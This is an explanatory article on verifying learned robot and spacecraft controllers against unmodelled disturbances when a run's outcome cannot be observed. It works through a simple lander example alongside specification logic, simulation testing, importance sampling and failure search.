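# Verifying learned controllers against unmodelled disturbances when the outcome cannot be observed

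## Learned controllers, unmodelled disturbances and outcomes nobody sees

A learned controller is a trained program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors, wheels or thrusters of a physical system. It replaces the control law that an engineer would otherwise derive by hand from a model of the system. Research groups have run learned controllers on racing drones, walking robots, robot arms and, in 2025, a small satellite. Such a program is mostly called a policy in the technical literature.

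Verifying a learned controller means gathering enough evidence to predict, before a run, what it will do. This is hard if the vehicle meets forces that its designers left out of their model, or if nobody can see how the run ends. Engineers have decent ways of coping with either problem alone, but the two together are much harder to handle.

### Plant, policy and loop

Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Sensors measure its state (position, speed, orientation), the policy computes a command, the actuators carry it out, the plant moves, and the sensors measure again. This cycle may take a second on a satellite and a few hundredths of a second on a robot arm. Each command changes the state on which the next command depends, so the plant and controller form a closed loop.

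A disturbance is any influence on the plant, its sensors or its actuators that the controller did not command, such as a gust of wind, a drifting gyroscope, or a battery whose voltage sags when the motors draw a lot of current. In *ADAPT*, a method for moving policies from a simulator to a different system, Harrison, Garg and colleagues write the real system's next state as f(state, command) + w, where f is the simulator's prediction and w is the disturbance at that step. They assume that w lies in some bounded set W. Anything the simulator leaves out is included in w. A disturbance is unmodelled when the model that the designers used for training, testing or proof omitted it or allowed only for smaller ones.

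Verification requires some assumption about W. Harrison and colleagues note that the problem is intractable if the simulator may be wrong in any way and by any amount. An engineer can instead verify the controller against disturbances up to a stated size, then look for signs that the real ones are larger.

Within its design range, a closed loop shrinks errors, provided that commands have roughly the effect they had in training. If a sensor reads slightly wrong, the command is slightly wrong too, and the plant moves to a slightly unusual state, which becomes the policy's next input. If the policy responds badly to unusual states, the next command is worse. Unlike an image classifier, whose error on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph, a controller largely produces its own future inputs, so a small mistake can lead a vehicle, step by step, into conditions the controller was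 not trained for.

### Training in simulation

Most learned controllers of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The designers write a simulator of the plant and a reward function, which gives each step a higher score when the error is smaller. A policy that starts with random weights controls the simulated plant for a run, called an episode. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make commands that led to higher total reward more likely, and the updated policy runs another episode. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the training objective as the expected discounted return. This is the average, over many runs, of the sum of γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

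This takes a lot of practice. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used about 100 million simulated samples to teach a robot arm to push a puck across a table. Training took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. A real arm would have needed weeks, and the near-random commands of early training could have damaged it.

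The drawback is that training optimises the policy for the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can reach a high score simply by exploiting modelling errors, which do not exist on the hardware. They list many effects that simulators commonly omit or simplify, including frames that bend under load, turbulence, worn joints, motors that weaken as they heat up, delays in the power electronics, and undisclosed filters in the manufacturer's firmware.

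The standard remedy is domain randomisation, in which designers train the policy on a family of simulators. Peng and colleagues did this by varying 95 parameters in their simulation of the arm and the puck. They drew new values for masses, friction, damping, table height and other properties at the start of each episode and held them fixed throughout, but changed the time between commands and the sensor noise at every step. On the real arm, their best policy moved the puck to its target in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy trained without any variation failed in all ten of its trials. The better policy also had a memory of past states and commands, which it could use to infer the puck's properties. A fairer comparison is with a memoryless policy trained on varied physics, which succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, so randomisation still accounts for most of the gain.

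Peng and colleagues' tests in which they held one effect fixed and varied the rest are more informative about unmodelled disturbances. Omitting one effect undid most of the benefit of varying all the others. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% when the time between commands was held constant in training (17 trials), and to 25% without simulated sensor noise (12 trials). With so few trials, the exact figures deserve little weight, but drops of that size are hard to attribute to chance.

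A network that does well inside its training range can fail outside it because training fits its weights so that its outputs suit the training inputs. This fit constrains the output quite tightly for new inputs that lie among the training inputs, but nothing constrains it for inputs well beyond them. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), who built the learned controller for the InnoCube satellite, list this tendency to interpolate well and extrapolate badly among the method's disadvantages.

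Randomisation widens the training range only for the parameters that somebody chose to vary. Harrison and colleagues say that it may do nothing for changes outside those parameters, the "unknown unknowns". An automated variant widens or narrows each parameter's range depending on how well the policy performs at the edges of that range, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that it still adapts only the parameters that the designers selected.

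Designers cannot simply vary everything as widely as possible during training. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested this approach in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum and a second simulator in place of a real one. The pendulum in the second simulator had a mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5, both hidden from the learner. A policy trained on masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3.0, a range that contains the true values, scored −749, where a score nearer zero is better. Training with both values wrongly guessed as 1.0 gave −771, which was not significantly different statistically. Training with values estimated from 50 measured runs gave −337. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained to handle the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum, though they allow that wide ranges may also need longer training than they gave.

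Their pendulum was an easy case, with two unknown numbers and no missing physics. They acknowledge that missing physics is the main source of error on real robots and that broad randomisation may be more useful there. The study therefore does not settle how to train for unmodelled disturbances, but it gives reason to doubt the common reassurance that a policy will cope because the true value lay inside the training range.

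A controller can still succeed outside the range. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid in ways their simulator did not model, and the policy still succeeded 91% of the time. Nobody could have known this without running the trials and watching where the puck went.

### How sight of the outcome is lost

It is often impossible to watch a controller while it operates. Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026, had two planned losses of contact with Earth, each with a different physical cause. *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, a commentary on the mission in Eurasia Review, stresses that the spacecraft flew established control software, with no learned controller in command. Contact would have been lost in the same way with a learned controller.

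On 6 April the Orion capsule passed behind the Moon, which blocked the path to NASA's ground antennas. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, a running log of the flyby, the blackout began at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time and ended at about 7:24 p.m. During the blackout, Orion made its closest approach to the lunar surface at 7:00 p.m. and reached its greatest distance from Earth two minutes later.

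Four days later, Orion entered the atmosphere at 7:53 p.m., travelling at 35 times the speed of sound. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026) records that a communications blackout began soon afterwards, which controllers expected to last about six minutes. At such speeds a capsule compresses and heats the air ahead of it until it is surrounded by plasma, an electrically charged gas. Good Morning America explained that this plasma lets no radio signals in or out. NASA had contact again by 8:00 p.m., the first parachutes opened at 8:03 and the capsule splashed down at 8:07.

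In both cases the outcome could still be observed later. Orion came out from behind the Moon on course, and NASA planned to retrieve the data stored on board after splashdown. During such a delay the ground cannot help, which matters a great deal for a vehicle that cannot stop and wait, but the evidence survives. A silent run, whose outcome nobody ever observes, is the harder case.

Silent runs have several causes. A satellite in low orbit is in view of a given ground station only briefly (InnoCube's passes lasted about 12 minutes at most), so operators cannot see the end of a manoeuvre that outlasts the pass unless the satellite stores the data and sends them later. Links can also fail without warning. Starlust's *Artemis II*, a news report, describes an unplanned dropout about 51 minutes after launch. It was short and harmless, but a failed transmitter on an uncrewed probe can end contact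 permanently. A vehicle that breaks up or hits the ground too hard stops transmitting just when its data matter most, and its memory may be destroyed too. A sensor can also fail while the link holds. Telemetry, the stream of measurements from vehicle to operators, then keeps arriving but no longer determines the vehicle's state. For instance, InnoCube's estimates of its wheel speeds were unreliable near zero speed.

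### Verification, validation and the missing run

Engineers use verification to check whether a system meets its stated requirement, and validation to check whether that requirement was right and whether the model behind it describes the world in which the system will operate. Suppose a requirement calls for a lander to touch down on target in winds of up to 10 metres per second. Tests can correctly verify that it does, but the lander may still miss if the landing site has gusts of 20 metres per second. Eurasia Review finds the same distinction in NASA's systems-engineering guidance, and adds that a system can follow its rules perfectly and still have the wrong rules for its flight.

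The simulator that trained a learned controller usually also tests it, so it is easy to confuse verifying the policy with validating the simulator. A million good simulated landings verify the policy against the simulator but do not test the simulator itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a model's strong performance does not on its own establish that the complete system behaves correctly in unforeseen conditions. Even a formally proved property of the model is useful in practice only once somebody has connected it to what the system must do.

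Failing to model a disturbance is a validation failure, and validation depends on real outcomes. Engineers normally discover a disturbance missing from their model by flying the vehicle, seeing that it missed its target, and working out what pushed it off course. They cannot do this when the outcome is unobserved, because they do not know that the vehicle missed.

The problem is worse because outcomes do not go missing at random. A lander that touches down safely may report an hour later, but one that crashed never will, so successes are overrepresented among the known results. Sometimes the disturbance and the loss of contact have the same cause. The air rushing past a re-entering capsule forms plasma that blocks radio signals, and it also exerts large, hard-to-predict forces that the controller must handle. Silence does not prove a crash, though, because a lander that touched down perfectly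 may have a broken antenna.

### A lander ten seconds from touchdown

A small example makes these difficulties concrete enough to calculate with. A lander descends under the control of a learned policy. Its sideways error e is its distance in metres from the line down to the target, positive to one side and negative to the other. Once a second the error changes according to

next e = g(e) + w

where g describes what plant and policy together do to the error in one second, and w is the disturbance in metres during that second. For arithmetic, take g(e) = 0.8e, so that the loop removes a fifth of the error at each step. (With a real network inside it, g would be a complicated function, and 0.8 might hold only for errors of the size met in training.) The designers modelled disturbances of at most 0.5 m per step in either direction, which is the disturbance bound W of the example. The requirement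 is that the error be at most 5 m, to either side, at touchdown. Contact ends ten steps before touchdown, and the last telemetry shows e = 1 m.

With no disturbance, the lander touches down 0.11 m from its target, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107. With a steady push of 0.5 m per step, the largest the designers allowed for, the error grows to 2.34 m, less than half the limit.

If a crosswind missing from the model pushes the lander 1.2 m per step, the error grows from 1 m to 2.0, 2.8, 3.44, 3.95, 4.36, 4.69 and 4.95 m. It reaches 5.16 m on the eighth step and 5.46 m at touchdown, so the lander fails its requirement. Each push is far smaller than 5 m, but the error accumulates because the wind adds more than the loop removes, even though the loop still removes a fifth of the error every second, as it did in training. If the wind rises only after contact ends, the operators' records are identical,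 ending with a reading of 1 m, whether the lander comes down 0.11 m or 5.46 m from its target.

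## Stating what the controller must do and what is assumed about disturbances

Checking whether a lander "lands safely" requires a definition of a safe landing. The designers of the lander that the crosswind blew off course defined it with a quantity (sideways error), a limit (5 m) and a time (touchdown). The lander failed by that definition, but the same descent would have been a success with a limit of 6 m.

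### From a wish to a formula

A specification for real landings needs several limits at once. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, count a simulated landing as safe only if position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle are all within limits at touchdown and both legs make contact. They advise against using the training reward to judge safety, because one policy can earn more reward than another and still land safely less often. Reward accumulates over the whole descent, so a smooth approach can offset a hard touchdown.

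Other limits apply over a period. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) requires an aircraft to stay within a set distance of its glide path, and to keep its airspeed and vertical speed within bounds from just before touchdown until just after. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) cites a rule for spacecraft that the commanded speed of a reaction wheel, which spins to turn the craft, must not exceed the wheel's maximum.

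Published requirements are often vaguer than this. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) flew a controller that learns in flight on a Cessna Citation II jet. Their paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, lists 15 requirements and marks which ones they checked, so readers can see which claims remain open. One requirement is an "acceptable" learning process under turbulence and wind. It gives no quantity, limit or time, so two engineers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether the controller met it. They did not check four of the requirements, including this one and coping with engine failure.

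Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a notation for writing such requirements exactly. An STL formula starts from comparisons such as "error below 5 m", joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds times with "always", "eventually" and "until". Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *mstlo*, give the example that, during the next 100 minutes, whenever a temperature exceeds 100 degrees it must return below 90 within 5 minutes. In symbols this is

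□[0,100] ( (T > 100) → ◇[0,5] (T < 90) )

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and the brackets hold the start and end of the period. If the clock starts at last contact, the lander's requirement is □[10,10] (|e| ≤ 5), or "at second 10, the error is at most 5 m to either side".

### Scoring a run

A plain pass or fail hides how close a run came to the limit. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore graded each run by how much change it could absorb before the verdict flipped. Engineers call this grade the robustness score. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the rules for computing it:

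- A comparison scores its margin, so "error at most 5 m" scores 5 − |e|.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smallest score among its parts, and "or" takes the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over its period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A positive score is a pass and a negative score is a fail. The lander scores 4.89 with no disturbance, 2.66 with the steady push of 0.5 m per second, and −0.46 with the crosswind of 1.2 m per second.

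Now suppose the crosswind blows for eight seconds and then stops. The error climbs from 1 m to 5.16 m at second 8, then shrinks to 4.13 m and finally to 3.30 m at touchdown. The score is 5 − 3.30 = 1.70, so the run passes. If the requirement were "always within 5 m during the last ten seconds", the score would be the smallest margin of the whole descent, −0.16 at second 8, and the run would fail. The stricter requirement is right if there is a cliff beside the descent path, but unnecessary over open ground.

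The score can also be used to show that the requirement holds under disturbances. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a run has a given score, any run that stays less than that distance from it also passes. The undisturbed descent scores 4.89 m. Pushes of up to 0.5 m per second can move the lander at most 2.23 m from that descent, so every descent with such pushes passes, and the engineer doesn't need to simulate each one. Pushes of 1.2 m per second can move it 5.36 m, which is more than 4.89 m, so the guarantee no longer applies. The engineer still has to work out how far a given disturbance can move the vehicle, which is easy here but hard with a real network in the loop.

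When a requirement joins several limits with "and", its overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins, regardless of their units. A comfortable 0.3 metres per second of spare speed would therefore count as worse than a tight 0.4 metres of spare distance. Dividing each margin by its own limit before comparing them avoids this.

A precise formula can also state the wrong requirement, and people often miss the error. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules in this logic for a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept rules as valid, so they were mostly right about valid rules and mostly wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, and participants were about as confident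 when wrong as when right. Only 13 of the 62 knew formal methods well, so specialists may do better, but familiarity raised scores only modestly.

Language models can draft the translation from words into logic, though *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and need close supervision. Designers can guard against errors with little effort by inventing a few runs, including some that everybody agrees should fail, and scoring them before relying on the formula. The eight-second crosswind is a good run to include because it forces the designers to say which requirement they meant.

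### Listing what can disturb the loop

A requirement is incomplete unless it states the disturbances under which the controller must meet it. Jiang and Yang's probability of a safe landing holds only for the distribution of winds, sensor noise and starting conditions from which they draw their test runs. The University of York's guidance page *Verification of the learned model* treats stating and checking such assumptions as a difficulty for every verification method, whether based on tests or analysis.

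A workable way to list disturbances is to go once around the loop and ask, at each point, what could enter there, how large it could be and how long it could last. For the lander this might give:

| Where it enters | Example | Effect on the lander | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force on the plant | Light wind | Pushes it up to 0.5 m each second | Modelled |
| Force on the plant | Strong crosswind | Pushes it 1.2 m each second | Known but left out |
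| Sensor | Position reads 1 m too high | Pushes it 0.2 m each second the other way, and falsifies the telemetry | Known but left out |
| Actuator | Thruster at half strength | Loop removes a tenth of the error each second instead of a fifth | Known but left out |
| Delay | Command arrives a second late | Correction fits the previous second's error | Known but left out |
| Physical parameter | Lander is lighter after burning fuel | Each correction moves it further than intended | Known but left out |

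The thruster fault shows why it matters where a disturbance enters the model. With half the thrust and a steady wind push of 0.5 m, the lander touches down 3.61 m off, still within its limit. But the missing thrust also counts towards the disturbance w. By the last second it adds about 0.35 m to the wind's 0.5 m, so the total exceeds the disturbance bound although the wind alone does not. A bound based only on weather records would leave out the missing thrust.

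A disturbance belongs in the modelled group only if its size is specified. Konatala and colleagues, for example, let the aircraft's centre of gravity shift by up to 5 cm forward or back and several aerodynamic coefficients vary by up to 10%, so an 8 cm shift is outside their model even though they list centre of gravity. For any known disturbance left out of the model, the designers should record why. They may have omitted it because it is rare or, much more worryingly, because nobody knew how to simulate it.

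The table cannot list disturbances that nobody has thought of. Designers can only make that group smaller by identifying more disturbances, and they have three main ways of doing so. In a hazard analysis, they work out what follows if each component or connection fails or behaves oddly. They can also check records of past flights for disturbances that no analysis suggested, and ask reviewers from outside the project, who may recognise a problem they have met elsewhere.

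All three help, but none is sufficient. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, find that standard risk analysis is good at tracing component failures through the connections engineers designed but poor at finding unintended interactions, such as insulating foam from the Space Shuttle's fuel tank striking its wing.

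The Shuttle's history also shows how wrong engineering judgement can be. In 1982 a firm relied on it to estimate the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another analyst relied more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. A later reconstruction, using everything learned from the programme, put the risk for the first flight at about 1 in 12. Using the same method, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before the 25th flight, in which Challenger was destroyed, was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time.

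These reconstructions are themselves models, but counts of rocket failures support the same conclusion. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run. Some of the early failures had causes that had been foreseen, but new vehicles plainly encounter problems that their designers had not dealt with.

Both Shuttle accidents had causes that engineers knew about but underrated. The booster seals could fail in the cold, and foam could damage the orbiter. The middle group therefore deserves as much suspicion as the unknown one, and earlier successes are a bad reason to leave a disturbance in it.

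Any change of material, route or software can also add to the unknown group, so the list needs reviewing after every change. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, many more pieces broke off and struck the orbiter, and according to Benjamin and colleagues the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. For the unknowns that remain after a review, they recommend a margin between calculated and permitted risk. The lander has a similar margin. From an error of 1 m, it can withstand a steady push of nearly 1.1 m per second, more than twice what its designers modelled.

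### Replacing an outcome that nobody can see

The lander's requirement concerns second 10, but the last telemetry comes from second 0. Deshmukh and colleagues handle unfinished runs by computing the lowest and highest scores over every possible ending. If both are positive, the run has passed. If both are negative, it has failed. Otherwise the verdict is what *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown". For the lander, the highest possible score is 5 and the lowest is unbounded, because the telemetry doesn't rule out a hurricane. More data normally settle an unknown verdict, but none arrive in a silent run.

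We can resolve this by assuming that some endings will not happen. If every later push is at most 0.5 m and the loop keeps removing a fifth of the error, the score must lie between 2.66 and 5, so the lander has passed. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) does the same for a spacecraft approaching another in orbit, using the equations of motion and the limits on thrust to exclude physically impossible endings.

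This gives a substitute condition that operators can check at last contact and that implies success if the stated assumptions hold afterwards. For the lander, the condition could be that the error at last contact is at most 5 m. This is enough because, in one step, an error of 5 m shrinks to 4 m and a push adds at most 0.5 m, so the error never gets back to 5 m. Deriving such a condition for a loop with a real network in it takes more advanced mathematics.

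The substitution shifts the burden of proof onto the assumptions without reducing it. By touchdown, the 1 m error that the operators saw accounts for only 0.11 m, whereas the pushes they did not see account for up to 2.23 m, so most of the possible error rests on what they assumed rather than what they observed. If the reading of 1 m came one second before touchdown, the lander would succeed against any final push of up to 4.2 m, and the operators would need to assume much less about the wind.

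Assumptions moved in this way need their own evidence. Tedrake's lecture *Deployable Robotics (Part II)* describes a European safety study of ACAS II, an onboard system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The analysts first calculated how much the system's logic would reduce risk if surveillance were perfect and pilots responded ideally to every instruction. They then estimated how often these and other conditions would fail, and combined the two sets of figures into a risk for the whole system. The first figure alone would have been correct but of little use to a passenger, because it left out those failures.

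A condition that is easy to check can also hold when the real requirement is not met. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace (2023), at the scheduled landing time the lander was upright, moving at less than 1 metre per second, and at zero altitude by its own estimate. It was actually about 5 km above the surface, so a check based on those readings would have wrongly confirmed a landing. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface.

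The trouble began when the lander crossed a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The measured altitude jumped, and the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. This filter was meant to protect the lander against faulty sensors. ispace had changed the landing site after its main design review, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the route. The cliff was therefore a disturbance left out of the tests, and it corrupted the estimate that the convenient condition depended on. A substitute condition is safer if it rests on a measurement that the controller's software cannot discard.

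Images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter later confirmed the outcome. The orbiter photographed the area on 26 April, and its camera team found at least four pieces of debris by comparing the pictures with an older image.

A claim table separates what operators have checked from what they have assumed. In the lander's table, the overall case depends mostly on the third row, which has the weakest evidence.

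| Claim | Assumption | Evidence | Who or what can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error at last contact is at most 5 m | The position sensor is off by no more than 4 m | Last telemetry, which reads 1 m | Operators, as contact ends |
| The loop then removes a fifth of the error each second | Thrusters respond as in training, and errors stay within the training range | Simulated descents, and telemetry from earlier in this descent | Engineers before the flight; an onboard recorder during the silence, if it survives |
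| Disturbances of all kinds add at most 0.5 m each second | Conditions stay within the model until touchdown | Weather records, and gaps between predicted and measured positions before contact ended | Nobody at the time; an onboard recorder, if it survives |
| The lander touches down within 5 m of its target | The three claims above all hold | The calculation that links them | Nobody at the time; a camera overhead or a recovery team later |

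## Testing the controller in simulation

Simulated descents are the main evidence for one claim in the lander's table, that the loop keeps removing a fifth of the error each second. Engineers can run a simulator thousands of times without breaking anything, and they see how every run ends. The strength of this evidence depends on how they choose the disturbances.

### Random sampling

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw a starting state and a set of disturbances at random from the model, run the closed loop to the end, score the run against the requirement, and repeat. The share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate. The method needs only the controller's commands, so it works with any network.

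Simulation results apply only to the conditions included in the model. The controller would pass three million simulated descents with pushes of at most 0.5 m per second, but none of them would be evidence of how it handles a crosswind of 1.2 m per second.

How disturbances vary over time matters as much as their size. Suppose the designers replace the hard limit of 0.5 m with a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m per second. The lander fails about once in 5,000 descents if the simulator draws one wind per descent and keeps it steady, but practically never if the simulator draws a new push from the same distribution every second, because the pushes mostly cancel. Weather records that list only how often each wind speed occurs fit both simulators equally well, so the designers could pick the wrong one without noticing.

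Random sampling is also slow when failures are rare. As *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains, the number of runs needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If a failure happens once in a million runs, engineers need ten million runs to see it about ten times.

### What a clean record proves

Often no run fails, but the engineers can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the controller fails in a fraction p of the simulated conditions, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make it even less likely that every run passes, so after 3,000 runs without a failure the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. When no run fails, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.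 A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the controller does not change between them, and both conditions are easy to break. Simulating 3,000 small variations on one windy afternoon gives much less evidence than 3,000 independent runs. If the engineers retrain the controller after a failure and then repeat the old runs, a clean record mainly shows that it has learned those runs.

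Even when both conditions hold, the limit of 0.1% applies only to the distribution in the simulator. Suppose that 5% of real runs meet something outside that distribution, and that nobody knows how the controller behaves there. In the worst case it fails every time, so the limit on the overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Ten times as many simulated runs would lower this figure only from 5.10% to 5.01%. Reducing the share of unfamiliar runs from 5% to 2% would lower it to 2.1%, and evidence that the controller survives half of the unfamiliar runs would lower it to 2.6%. After the first few thousand runs, engineers therefore gain far more by improving the simulator, or by testing the controller under conditions the simulator doesn't model, than by adding more runs of the same simulation. The 5% share of unfamiliar runs is an assumption that only data from the real vehicle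 can support.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more information from each run when failures are rare. Engineers draw disturbances from a distorted distribution in which failures are common, then weight each run to correct for the distortion. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the weight as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the disturbance x in the original model and q(x) is its density in the distorted one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

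When the lander faces one steady wind per descent, it fails if the wind pushes it more than about 1.10 m per second towards the side it is already on, or more than 1.14 m per second the other way. The true failure rate is 0.020%. If the engineers centre the bell curve for the wind on 1.1 m per second instead of zero, about half the runs fail, and a failed run with a wind of exactly 1.1 m per second counts as only 1/830 of a failure. A few thousand runs are then enough for a precise estimate.

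That estimate is 0.013%, about a third too low. Winds from the other side that are strong enough to cause a failure almost never occur in the distorted sample, so the estimate omits their share of the failures. The results look fine because the engineers see plenty of failures and the estimate hardly changes as they add runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. If one of the missing winds did occur, its weight would be about a billion, and that single run would dominate the estimate.

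The engineers could fix this by centring half the draws on each side, but only if they knew that failures occur on both sides. Adaptive versions of the method search for the failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* warns that one common version becomes less stable when there are several separate failure regions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs, but the guarantee applies only to the modelled distribution. Importance sampling is worth using when the engineers trust the disturbance model and have some idea of how the controller fails.

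### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for any run that breaks the requirement, however unlikely. The search program simulates a run, computes its robustness score (how far the run was from failing), changes the disturbances, and keeps the changes that lower the score. It stops at the first negative score, which means the run failed. For the lander with pushes of at most 0.5 m, a good search would lower the score from 4.89 to 2.66 but no lower. If the engineers allowed pushes of up to 1.2 m, the search would reach −0.46.

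With a real network, unlike with the lander, nobody knows the lowest possible score in advance. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the score has kinks and many local low points, partly because it is calculated using minima and maxima. A search can therefore settle at one of these points and miss a failure elsewhere. One remedy is FalsifyAI, a tool described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). It also keeps disturbances that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the controller's behaviour the tests have exercised.

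A search guided by training reward can fail completely when the controller is good. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of the cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances an upright pole. Every successful run earns the same reward, so reward cannot distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one. Their alternative ignores reward, starts with the conditions that look hardest, such as a high initial speed for a lander, and places each new test as far as possible from earlier ones. It needed less than half as much testing as random sampling. They spread the tests out because earlier research had found controllers that pass a hard case and fail an easier one, and because some of the failures they mapped were isolated points rather than continuous regions.

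*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways earlier comparisons of search methods inflated their failure counts. Some included failures recorded during training, which the final controller might no longer repeat, and some started the search from known failures and counted them again when they reappeared. Rerunning every case with the final controller and counting only new failures avoids both problems.

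A falsifier may also return a failure too improbable to matter. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures instead. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train a second agent that chooses the disturbance at each step. This agent loses reward for improbable disturbances and for runs that end safely, so it does best by causing a failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a notable early use was on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, where the method searched for the most likely flight paths that ended in a collision.

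"Likely" here means likely under the disturbance model. If the lander's model draws a new push every second, the most likely failure is a series of pushes that grow from 0.24 m in the first second to 1.78 m in the last, because the loop has little time to correct a late push. A steady wind of 1.1 m is less likely under this model, though it may be much more common in real weather.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on software that drives a commercial truck: random sampling, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The truck's planner follows hand-written rules rather than learned ones, but the methods treat it as a black box either way. In the simulation, one vehicle cuts in front of another on a motorway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the other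 vehicle's position. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on random noise patterns, keeps the least safe 30% of its runs, retrains on those, and repeats.

| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

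The 2,000 random runs without a failure limit the truck's failure rate to about 0.15% under the noise model. None of the percentages above is the failure rate itself, and the 94.6% measures how well the second agent had learned to cause crashes. The noise in that agent's collisions was also much less probable than in those found by diffusion-based sampling. Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing is prone to mode collapse, in which the agent finds one way to cause a crash and keeps repeating it, so a thousand failures may reflect a single weakness.

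The result also depends on how well the engineers tune the search. With one learning rate, 96% of the training runs ended in a collision. With a rate six times lower or about three times higher, only 3% did, although the truck's software was the same. An engineer who tried only a bad setting might conclude that the truck was safe. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless the same search has found known faults in a similar controller.

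### Disturbances withheld from training

All these methods use disturbances that somebody has put in the simulator. Engineers cannot simulate a disturbance that nobody has thought of, but they can imitate the situation by keeping some kinds of disturbance out of training entirely and injecting them only in tests. They can then observe how the controller responds to something its training did not prepare it for.

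Testers start with a small disturbance of one kind, run the controller from many starting states, and increase the disturbance in steps until a run fails. They then report the failure margin, which is the largest size at which every run passed. The margins below are for the lander starting from an error of 1 m, with each disturbance acting in the worse direction, and are rounded down.

| Withheld disturbance | Margin in still air | Margin with the modelled steady push of 0.5 m |
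|---|---|---|
| Extra steady push | 1.09 m per second | 0.59 m per second |
| Gust in the last second | 4.89 m | 2.66 m |
| Constant bias in the position sensor | 5.48 m | 2.98 m |
| Loss of thrust | Passes with no thrust at all | 82% loss |
| Late commands (thrusters idle until the first one arrives) | Passes with any delay | 6-second delay |

A pass rate would leave out almost all of this. The lander passes every run within the modelled wind, and would still pass them if its margin for sensor bias were 3 cm instead of 3 m. The table also shows why engineers should leave the ordinary disturbances switched on. In still air the lander passes with dead thrusters because nothing moves it away from the target, but in the modelled wind the same fault puts it 6 m off.

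The lander's simple formula gives these margins directly, but for a real network the engineers have to find them by simulation. They should also test intermediate disturbance sizes, because a controller that survives a large disturbance can still fail under a smaller one. Once they add a withheld disturbance to the training, they need a different one for the next test.

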